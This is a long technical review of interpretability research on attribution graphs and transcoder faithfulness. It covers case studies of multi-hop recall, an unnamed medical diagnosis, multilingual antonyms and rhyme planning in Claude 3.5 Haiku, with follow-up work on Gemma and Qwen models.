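A lower probability for the original answer isn't strong evidence by itself, because many large changes to the model's activations could cause that. A specific new answer is much better evidence. If someone replaces Texas features with California features and the model then writes "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The best case studies have results of this kind.

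### How well graphs predict interventions in general

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests that didn't depend on handpicked groups. In the first, they took 20 prompts, ablated each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the output did, so the indirect paths carry useful information. The feature's activity was the weakest predictor of the three.

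The second test checked the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another. The researchers ablated each feature over three layers, starting with its own, and recorded the proportional change in the features downstream. Averaged over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between graph influence and measured effect was 0.72. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, so the graph separated strong connections from weak ones fairly well.

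The test behind the 0.72 figure used absolute values, so it didn't check whether a feature promoted or suppressed its target. Some targets were inside the three altered layers, where agreement on direct effects is automatic. The description of the test doesn't name the model, so it's unclear whether 0.72 is a result for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The third test measured mechanistic faithfulness more directly. The researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects in later layers. They froze attention in both models and altered one token position at a time, along a random direction, along the direction that a particular feature detects, or by changing an earlier feature.

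One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity compares directions, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated. A difference in direction alone could account for the error, because two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared difference of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

After that, the errors compounded. The direction of the effect in the replacement model gradually drifted away from the original's, and its size could become very wrong. The authors suspect that frozen normalisation is the cause, because it stops the replacement model from scaling a growing disturbance back down as the original does. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had similar results for direction. Their squared error started lower, but it grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

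These measurements come from the 18-layer model, and the detailed results are for its largest CLT, which has 10 million features. In that appendix, the similarity after one layer ranges from about 0.6 to 0.8. Larger CLTs reconstructed the model's activity better and had more interpretable features than smaller ones, but they were, if anything, slightly less faithful. Claude's CLT has nearly twice the reconstruction error, and the evidence for its faithfulness comes mostly from the interventions in the case studies.

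Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the third test seems to conflict with the success of those interventions. Both results can hold, because a case study checks the direction of change in a few groups and the output, while the cosine measures the whole internal state. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level" and have substantial room for improvement.

### The right output by the wrong steps

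The analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows how a graph could be unfaithful. A loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features appears in the analogy's per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph but not in its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph.

Suppressing the Copenhagen features should weaken the answer "Denmark" under either account, so that experiment can't show which one is right. Suppressing the early Denmark features would be a better test. If the PLT graph is right, this should reduce the later Copenhagen activity in the original model. Under the CLT graph, that activity should not change, because the Copenhagen features are fixed before any Denmark feature becomes active. A researcher with only the CLT graph would have no reason to run this test.

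In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (August 2025), Chris Olah, who co-wrote both Anthropic papers, writes that he had underappreciated how much changed when the field moved from dictionaries that describe a model's activity to transcoders that imitate its computation. A description of activity can be awkward without being misleading, but an imitation can be easy to interpret and accurate on familiar text while using different steps from the model's, and then fail on unfamiliar text.

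His example is a small network that calculates the absolute value of each number in a list:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learned these two functions for each position, which is the correct mechanism. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this list and produced its answer. The transcoder had memorised the list, although the original network doesn't treat it specially.

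The transcoder memorised the answer for the repeated list because the sparsity penalty favours using fewer active features, and the memorised answer needs one where the correct method needs three. When Olah also trained the transcoder to match how the network's output responds to small changes in its input, the memorising feature disappeared. He presents these results as preliminary and warns that a perfect match of this kind may not be desirable in real models.

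Olah also argues that a transcoder can diverge only so far from the model, because it has to match the model at every layer. Two sorting programs whose memory matches after every step are probably the same program. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that this limit can be weak for CLTs. Its toy network calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the parts of the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them.

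The version of that paper on the forum LessWrong reports that the researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. The CLT reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The real network can't calculate the answer without its second-layer neuron. A PLT trained on the same network kept the second step.

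The authors blame the sparsity penalty, which is lower per layer for features that write to many layers. This is true even before the tanh levels off, because ten output vectors of length 1 have a combined length of only √10, or about 3.2.

They then looked for signs of the same effect in real language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while a PLT trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while those in the PLT graphs were spread across the model.

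The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the CLT graph, the completion looked like pure memorisation. The PLT graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which the researchers couldn't find in the CLT. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made Gemma write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

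The authors concede that nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the CLT could be right and the extra steps could be artifacts of the PLT. But by Anthropic's own standard, a specific change in the model's output is good evidence that the verb features matter. The result is one example in another model with another group's CLT, and it doesn't show that any of the Claude graphs is wrong.

One reader of the post asked why anyone should care about the missing step if a one-layer CLT can get the right answer everywhere. The authors replied that a CLT is meant to teach people how the model solved the task. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values it hadn't seen. This is a fair request, and the test would connect the dispute to something measurable.

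A fix may not be simple either. The researchers would prefer to penalise each layer's output vectors separately, which would remove the discount, but they hadn't tested this. One reader tried a similar penalty on a Qwen 3 model and saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers.

### Whether another analysis would find another circuit

A circuit that passes its tests may not be the only one that would pass them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this problem in very small networks trained on Boolean functions, where researchers can list every candidate explanation and apply the usual criteria to each. They found that incompatible explanations passed, sometimes because several parts of a network qualified as the circuit and sometimes because one part had several valid interpretations. Nobody can make such a list for Claude or know how many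 rival circuits would pass the tests in the case studies.

Olah gives a partial answer in his note. He separates faithfulness from simplicity, and he is less worried about a mechanism that people can describe in several ways, since that mostly makes the work harder. This helps only when the rival descriptions agree about the steps, and the two explanations of the MIT licence do not.

A circuit may also depend on the exact prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat finding a circuit as estimating from a sample, with an error that researchers should report. They found that small changes to the data or the settings gave "vastly different circuits". *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites their finding that paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits markedly, and proposes a method meant to guarantee that a circuit stays stable when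 the set of examples changes.

Much of that instability comes from fast approximations and from averaging over datasets. Attribution graphs avoid both, because they use exact linear effects on one prompt. But Méloux and colleagues also found high variability in exact measurements on single inputs. That variability does not undermine an existence proof, which concerns only the prompt the researchers tested. A claim about how Claude generally handles such questions would require repeating the experiment on many rewordings.

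Features also need a baseline. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which use a dictionary of features to reconstruct a model's activity at one point. In many settings, autoencoders for Pythia language models with random weights scored about as well for interpretability and reconstruction as those for the trained models. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a feature plays a part in anything the model has learned.

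Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparison with untrained models, but Anthropic's interpretability tests did not include this comparison. The criticism is weaker against the interventions that change Claude's answer from one correct capital to another, because an untrained model doesn't know any capitals.

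## Multi-step recall and the concept between question and answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", at a probability of 98%. A person would probably take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model could do the same within one forward pass, or it could recall Austin directly from Dallas because the two appeared together so often in its training text. Both routes give the same answer, so the output alone can't show which one the model used. Lindsey and colleagues examined the model's internal computation and found evidence of both routes.

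### From Dallas to Austin

The graph has six main supernodes. Three correspond to words in the prompt: "capital", "state" and "Dallas". The other three took more judgment to label:

- The Texas group contains features for various contexts to do with the state, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. One responds to Texan law and government, which has no bearing on this question, but here it works as a sign of Texas like the others.
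- The "say a capital" group pushes the model towards naming some capital. One of its features promotes US state capitals. Another promotes national capitals, although it is most active on lists of US states and their capitals.
- The "say Austin" group promotes that one token. It includes a feature that is active on texts about landmarks in central Texas.

The Dallas features, with some help from the "state" features, activate the Texas group. In parallel, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" group. Texas and "say a capital" then both make "Austin" more likely, partly by acting directly on the output and partly through the "say Austin" group. A shortcut edge also runs straight from Dallas to "say Austin", bypassing Texas.

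Lindsey and colleagues compare the arrangement to a "coherent feedforward loop", a pattern common in living systems. One part acts on another both directly and through an intermediate, and both routes push in the same direction. They point out that someone who looked only for two-step reasoning in this prompt, and found it, could easily have missed the shortcut.

(One late feature works against the answer. It is active when "Austin" is the likely next word, and it makes "Austin" less likely. The authors have seen many such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure of their exact role.)

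To test the graph, the researchers set the activity of one group of features at a time to −2 times its normal level in Claude itself. Four of the five published experiments cut the probability of "Austin" from 98% to 6% or less. In the fifth, it fell only to 91%. That was presumably the experiment on the "state" features, which have only a minor part in the graph.

Suppressing the Dallas features also weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" nearly unchanged. The model then named other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. It still represented that the answer should be a state capital, but no longer which state the question concerned.

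By contrast, suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but had little effect on the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model wrote things that aren't capitals, even though the Dallas and Texas features were still active. The Texas features therefore don't produce "Austin" on their own. The researchers had expected the word "capital" to matter, but they had not expected the model to need separate features for naming one.

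### Replacing Texas

If the answer really depends on a Texas step, then putting another state in place of Texas should change the answer to that state's capital. The swap for California did make the model answer "Sacramento", and the researchers repeated it with features from four other questions:

| City in the other question | Features added | Strength of the added features | New answer | Probability |
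|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still contained "Dallas" each time, and no memorised link leads from Dallas to Sacramento or Constantinople, so the new answers must have come from the features the researchers added. This is the study's best evidence that the intermediate concept can determine the answer.

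The replacements that weren't US states had to be amplified much more. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a circuit for answering a question about a state. That seems plausible, but the 8× results are also weaker evidence, because at eight times their usual activity, features for China might promote "Beijing" through close association alone, without any step that looks up a capital. Adding the same features to a prompt that doesn't ask for a capital would be a useful control. The two American swaps are less open to this objection because the features were closer to their normal range.

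The swap also can't show how much the shortcut matters without intervention. Suppressing the Texas features at −2× pushes the model away from everything they normally promote, including "Austin", and this could overwhelm the shortcut as well. The experiments therefore establish that the two-step route works in Claude and can control the answer, but not how much of the original 98% came through it.

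### A diagnosis that the prompt never names

In the medical study, Claude has to infer the intermediate concept from several clues. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude then has to name one other symptom worth checking. Its two most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are important signs of preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure and can cause serious complications.

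Although the word "preeclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt, some of the active features respond most strongly to that word, and others respond to symptoms of the condition or to any discussion of it. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model represents the unnamed diagnosis with much the same mechanisms it uses when the word does appear.

Pregnancy was by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. The pain, headache and liver results added less. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for further signs of the condition, including the two in the model's top answers. Features for a rival explanation, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active.

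The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia group at −2×. Most of the features for further signs of preeclampsia fell to zero, while those for gallbladder and bile duct disorders stayed at 98% of their normal activity. The model now suggested asking about decreased appetite, explaining that this could help confirm or rule out an inflamed gallbladder. This result resembles the switch from Austin to other capitals. The new question is sensible and belongs to the rival diagnosis already in the graph.

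The authors describe this as a single, brief study of a textbook case, and warn that it gives no reason to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert. They also include three shorter examples, as graphs without interventions. Two of them are fairly easy to follow:

- A woman develops an unusually severe headache at the gym, and the model suggests asking about neck stiffness. Features for bleeding around the brain promote this answer. Features for meningitis are active too, although meningitis isn't a likely diagnosis for her.
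- A student has a fever, confusion and a stiff neck, and the model suggests asking about a rash. Here the features for meningitis lead to the answer.

The third graph is only partly understood. The prompt describes a 45-year-old man who has become tired and short of breath over a month and whose ankles swell by evening. The model suggests asking about chest pain. Its graph contains features for heart failure, which, as expected, get their input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness. It also contains features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, but these get only weak input from the symptoms. It's unclear what activated them.

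Asking about chest pain makes very good sense here, because it is more typical of acute coronary syndrome than of heart failure. The graph doesn't show whether the model made that comparison or chose the question because acute coronary syndrome is immediately life-threatening. The model gave reasons of both kinds when it explained its answer afterward, but a model can write a good justification for an answer it reached in another way. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports a general impression from the medical prompts that the model uses many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

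### Opposites in three languages

Some of the "capital" features in the Dallas graph respond to the word for a capital city in several languages, including Chinese, Turkish and Hindi. In the antonym study, the researchers examined how widely features are shared across languages. They asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, with prompts such as "Le contraire de 'petit' est". Claude answered each time with the word for "big" or "large" in the language of the prompt.

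The three graphs have a similar structure. In each, multilingual features for smallness and for antonyms lead to a multilingual group of "say large" features. Other features detect the language of the text, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in a French sentence, and select the output features for that language. The prompt has three components: the operation (finding an antonym), the operand (small) and the language. If the model handles them separately, it should be possible to change each one without changing the other two.

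Lindsey and colleagues did this for all three prompts:

| Component changed | Strengths (old features, new features) | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation: antonym to synonym | −5×, +6× | "little" | "minuscule" | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Operand: small to hot | −0.5×, +1.5× | "cold" | "froid" | Chinese for "cold" |
| Language | −5×, +6× | Chinese for "big" | "big" | "grand" |

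The synonym and heat features both came from English prompts. When the researchers put them into the French and Chinese prompts, the model still answered in French and Chinese. If the features had encoded English words instead of concepts, English answers would have been more likely.

The change of operand is the most convincing of the three because it worked near the normal level of activity. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" acknowledges that the change of operation needed an unnatural strength, though it began to work at about 4× in every language. This shared threshold is some evidence that the three prompts use the same mechanism, since unrelated mechanisms would probably have had different thresholds.

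In the central step of these graphs, the antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing which words the attention heads attend to. An attribution graph doesn't show these changes. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" calls this a kind of "counterexample" that demonstrates a weakness in the method.

### How much the languages share

The multilingual groups in the three graphs contain 27 features. Of these, 20 are active on all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active in French but have too little influence on the French answer to be kept in the pruned graph. So the model represents the three questions with mostly the same features, but the features that matter most for the answer vary a good deal between languages.

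To see whether the sharing extends beyond short prompts, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they then calculated

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version)

For example, if an English paragraph activates 1,000 features and its French translation activates 1,000, and they share 500, the overlap is 500 / 1,500, or one third. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers also calculated this ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages for comparison.

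Translations of the same text shared the most features in the middle layers. The first and last layers were highly language-specific, which makes sense because the model has to read and write words in a particular language. Translations also shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the 18-layer research model. The difference between the two models was largest for language pairs with different scripts (English and Chinese, French and Chinese) and smaller for English and French.

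"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" links this to capability, suggesting that more capable models have more general representations. Two models are very little evidence for a trend. Their transcoders also differ and were trained on different text, which could explain part of the difference. Still, this test is a useful complement to the antonym study because nobody chose the paragraphs for having an interesting graph.

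Lindsey and colleagues take a position between researchers who argue that language models in effect think in English and those who have found representations that belong to no single language. They argue that the features in the middle of Claude are multilingual, but that English is the default output. The multilingual "say large" features often have a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Output in those languages depends more on features for saying a word in the specific language.

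English quotation marks promote the English word for "large" mainly by suppressing features that would otherwise hold it back, and have little direct effect on the English "say large" features. One of the suppressed features promotes the word for "large" in French and other Romance languages and makes it less likely in other languages, especially English. English is the default, which a French prompt has to override.

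### The same questions put to Gemma

Researchers have also tried these prompts on the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper about software for making attribution graphs, did this for the Dallas question. They found a group of Texas features between Dallas and the answer. They then set the Texas features to −4 times their activity and the California features to 10 times theirs:

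| Next token | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" | 44% | 9% |
| "Sacramento" | Not in the top five | 30% |
| "San" | Not in the top five | 11% |

Gemma's top answer changed in the same way as Claude's, but much less cleanly. Gemma gave "Austin" a lower probability to begin with, and the California intervention needed five times the strength it did in Claude. "San", which got 11%, is presumably the start of a name like San Francisco. If so, the California features partly shifted Gemma's answer toward a well-known Californian city instead of the capital.

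In a joint post of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations report that Gemma's graph for a reworded Dallas prompt contains both a step through Texas and shortcut paths from Dallas straight to Austin. This is the main structure that the researchers found in Claude. The agreement is encouraging but not fully independent evidence, because two of the four people who wrote *circuit-tracer* had also worked on the Claude papers, and they used the same kind of transcoder.

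There is less evidence for antonyms. The joint post includes a Gemma graph for the French question about the opposite of "petit", but does not analyze it or report an intervention. In the closest experiment, Hanna and colleagues studied a Spanish sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays and found separate features for basketball and for Spanish. Gemma normally continues the sentence with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2×, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed and the subject stayed the same, as in Claude. But the experiment used only one sentence, and nobody tried to change the operation or the operand.

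### How often models use the middle step

Researchers had studied two-step recall before the Claude papers. They call each step a hop and the unstated concept in the middle, here Texas, the bridge entity. According to Lindsey and colleagues, earlier work found that language models use explicit two-hop recall in some cases but not all, and that it doesn't fully explain their behavior. Finding both routes in the Dallas prompt is consistent with those results.

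Other earlier studies explained why a model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. Suppose a model works out "Texas" at layer 20, but only layers 10 to 15 can supply the capital of Texas. The information arrives too late, because a forward pass can't go back to earlier layers. Some of these researchers proposed giving earlier layers access to what later layers had worked out.

According to *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), tests can overestimate how well models combine facts if they ignore the possibility that a correct answer may have come from a memorised association. One remedy is to use only questions whose first and last items never occur together in the training text. The paper includes a case where the open model OLMo 7B still succeeded under this restriction, which is good evidence that models can combine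 facts without a shortcut.

The Dallas question would fail that filter because many texts mention Dallas and Austin together, so it would be worthless as a test of behaviour alone. The swap for California avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether the model could also have memorised the answer. But a question with such an easy shortcut is a poor guide to how a model handles less familiar facts.

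Results also depend on the type of question. The same 2024 study tried to read the bridge entity out of the internal vectors of another open model, Mistral 7B. This worked more often when the bridge was a country than when it was, say, a year of birth, and models were also better at combining facts when the bridge was a country. Like countries, US states are few and very common in text, so the Dallas prompt is probably one of the easier ones.

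Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about the order of the steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* applies the logit lens to a model trained on two-hop questions. The logit lens reads a vector from the middle of a model as if it were the final output. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation ("state containing" in the Dallas example). The paper treats that layer as the transition between the hops, which supports the simple account that one step follows the other.

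*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes how much such readings prove. It proposes instead that a model recalls several related facts with different probabilities, possibly including facts from a later hop, and then extracts the answer. The bridge entity usually has the highest probability early on, so a researcher who reads the model layer by layer will tend to see an orderly sequence even if the process is less orderly. The paper's interventions suggest that direct recall matters more in weaker models and on harder questions, where step-by-step reasoning is less reliable.

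The Claude experiments don't settle this dispute. Swapping the bridge entity changes the answer, which a layer-by-layer reading can't show. But the direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" is the kind of link that *Layer-Order Inversion* would predict. If that paper is right, the model should rely more on shortcuts for obscure questions. Attribution graphs also work worst on those questions, because the transcoder often lacks features for obscure concepts.

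*ImplicitHop* (2026) measures how often models succeed. It tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off, on questions built from facts in the database Wikidata:

| Source of the facts | Two hops | More hops |
|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | 37–64% correct | 12% or less from four hops |
| The prompt, under invented names | At least 94% correct | At least 94% up to three hops, then 29% or chance level at six |

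The models could recall each fact in the memory questions, so their errors came from failing to combine them. They did far better when the facts were in the prompt. This would be expected if stored facts are often retrieved too late. Attention can fetch a fact from the prompt at many layers, while a stored fact is available only at the layers that hold it.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that a smaller model can fail to use facts even when they are in the prompt. Its test has only seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question about a birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. None of the models the researchers trained reliably beat guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Any advantage over guessing mostly disappeared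 when they added 500 tokens of background text.

These models failed on birth years that were new in each prompt. Gemma, with a quarter of the parameters, gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin because Texas and its capital appeared many times in its training data. A model can therefore connect facts through a familiar concept without having a general ability to chain one fact to another.

These studies measure accuracy, not how often a model uses the middle step. Some correct answers may have come from shortcuts, and some wrong ones may have followed a correct first hop. No one has published a count of how often Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the middle step. Getting one would require a large set of questions, chosen without looking at their graphs, and a swap like the California one on each question.

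## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Claude infers Austin from Dallas within a single forward pass, but writing a rhyming couplet takes many passes. The last word of the second line has to make sense and rhyme with the first line. A model that writes one token at a time could improvise, writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it.

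Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the line's meaning jointly promoting a suitable word at the end of the second line. To test this, they gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

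### "Rabbit" on the newline

The researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through the model. Important parts of the graph turned out to be at the newline token, the line break after "grab it", where Claude had not yet written any of the second line:

- Features active on "it" activate features for the rhyme sounds "eet", "it" and "et".
- The rhyme features activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit".
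- At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features promote "say rabbit" features, which promote the word itself.

Other features in the full graph represent earlier sounds in the candidate words, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the second line can't have influenced the features on the newline. Those features remain available, and attention can still retrieve "rabbit" from the newline several passes later, when Claude has written "like a starving". A planning site is a token position whose internal state determines a later word in this way.

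The features aren't specific to planning. For example, the "green" feature that the team found at the same point in another poem is also active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. But in these poems, such features become active in an unusual place. The "rabbit" feature is active at the end of the couplet's first line, which mentions a carrot but no rabbit.

### Changing the planned word

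The team tested the graph by suppressing features for the planned words or the rhyme sounds at the newline, or by adding different ones. The probability of the last word changed substantially, as the graph predicted. They then repeated one intervention, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green", at each token in turn. It affected the last word only at the newline.

This result also shows that the newline can determine a particular word and not just a sound. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the newline must hold more than an instruction to rhyme with "it".

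To test whether the planned word "rabbit" also influenced the words before it, the researchers made a second graph, for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features were active in it, and they promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude dropped the comparison and wrote words that suited "habit" instead, so the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". This result matters because "like" comes three words before "rabbit", and a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line would not be expected to prepare for it that early.

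The researchers also had Claude regenerate the whole second line under each intervention, with 500 samples per experiment. The line's sentence structure changed to fit the new last word.

### How often Claude plans

To test the effect beyond one couplet, the team injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases (35 of 50, if they tried both words in every poem). In a poem about moonlight, "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and "rabbit" produced a line about the path of "a lone white rabbit". Both lines lead naturally to the injected word. The result was more forced in a poem about a bot named Claude, which "tried to be helpful and green".

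One of the published success cases for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare". This suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the word, but the case doesn't meet the criterion that the line end with the injected word. It's unclear whether the 70% includes this case.

The 70% is a measure of how often Claude follows a plan that someone else has put there. It doesn't show how often Claude makes one. For that, the relevant figure is in a footnote, where the authors say that they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They give two possible explanations for the other half:

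- The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may have no features for the planned words, so a plan was there but the method missed it.
- Claude may not always plan.

Both explanations are plausible. The CLT misses much of Claude's activity, and a rare rhyme word is less likely than "rabbit" to have its own feature. But a model that can plan may also improvise when the rhyme is easy, since many words rhyme with "light" and one of them will suit almost any line. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" doesn't report how many poems were investigated or how they were chosen, so "about half" is only a rough guide.

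### Forward and backward planning

The experiments on later models depend on what counts as a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen (April 2026), gives the most careful definition. Ameisen also worked on both Claude papers, and Hanna did this research on a fellowship at Anthropic.

Suppose a model has read n tokens. In their definition, it engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of some token or concept t that meets two conditions:

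1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. The planned word must come later than the very next token.
2. Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context that "licenses" t, meaning words that prepare for it and make it fit.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the second condition. A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning. But anyone can predict the word "is" without knowing the capital, so the Austin representation probably didn't cause the model to write "is". In that case, the model has not planned backwards.

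The definition requires causation because a future word can be easy to predict from a model's internals even without a plan, as with a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. The probe did fairly well for some models. They then replaced that activity, at every layer, with the activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, so the information the probe had found was related to the coming animal but mostly didn't determine it.

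Claude's couplet meets both conditions. Suppressing "rabbit" changes the last word, and it changes "like" too.

### Planning one word ahead in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for such plans in five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with a very short plan. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper", so it has to select the noun before it writes the article.

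The test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". All five models nearly always got "a", the more common answer, right. The two smallest never wrote "an", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the 4-billion and 8-billion models were in between.

Attribution graphs built with per-layer transcoders showed that features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", activated features for saying "an". Setting the noun features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. These effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so that the noun features could affect the output only directly. The noun features therefore act partly through an intermediate step, as the "rabbit" features act through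 the comparison features.

A similar test with "is" and "are" shows that the failures aren't simply due to getting the answer wrong. Given a story in which one dog is left, small models write that there "are 1 dog", so they have worked out the right number but not used it to choose the verb. A third test, with the Spanish articles "el" and "la", was less successful, and few planning features were active in it.

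### Couplets in the same models

To study the longer plan, Hanna and Ameisen had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. Each of the five models then wrote the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound.

The researchers made graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, they found a clear mechanism:

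1. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan.
2. Towards the end, features become active that recognise that a line of poetry is about to finish.
3. These features make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound are active.
4. The rhyme sound then promotes a rhyming word.

Interventions support this account. When, early in the second line, the researchers strengthened the features for an approaching line end, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. When they set these features to −5 times their activity, the same models' rhyming accuracy fell below 20% on couplets that had all rhymed before the intervention.

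In this mechanism, the model retrieves the sound when it needs it, which is close to the improvisation Anthropic's team had expected to find in Claude.

Even so, the rhyme features at the end of the first line pass the test for forward planning. When the researchers set them to −3 times their activity and added the features for another rhyme at 7 times theirs, the 14-billion-parameter model ended its line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, it rhymed 60% of the time.

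To test for backward planning, the researchers took the line the model wrote under the intervention and the line it would have written otherwise, and removed the last word from both. They then asked the model to finish each line while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had built the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, that line should have been easier to finish with it, but there was almost no difference between the two lines. When the researchers stopped steering, the model finished the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

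The two researchers, one of whom had helped discover planning in Claude, conclude that the models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan the line around it.

The conclusion isn't absolute, because in the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models the steered lines departed from the originals earlier than random sampling would explain, so the rhyme had some influence on the words in between. The test for backward planning may also be insensitive. The model could still see the first line, and the intervention supplied the rhyme sound, so the wording of the second line may have had little further effect on the rhyme.

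A minority of the graphs contained plans for particular words, over short distances. In one, a "night" feature became active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers tested such features by activating them while the models continued children's stories. One sentence about a girl who saw a cat then ended with her seeing it "in the night". The larger models were better at adapting the words before the target word, but even the 14-billion-parameter model produced the target word, adapted the words before it and stayed coherent in only about 10% of its outputs.

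### Evidence for planning in much smaller models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a very different conclusion. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and call implicit planning a "universal mechanism" present from 1 billion parameters up. They define forward and backward planning almost the same way as Hanna and Ameisen, but their method is simpler and doesn't need a transcoder.

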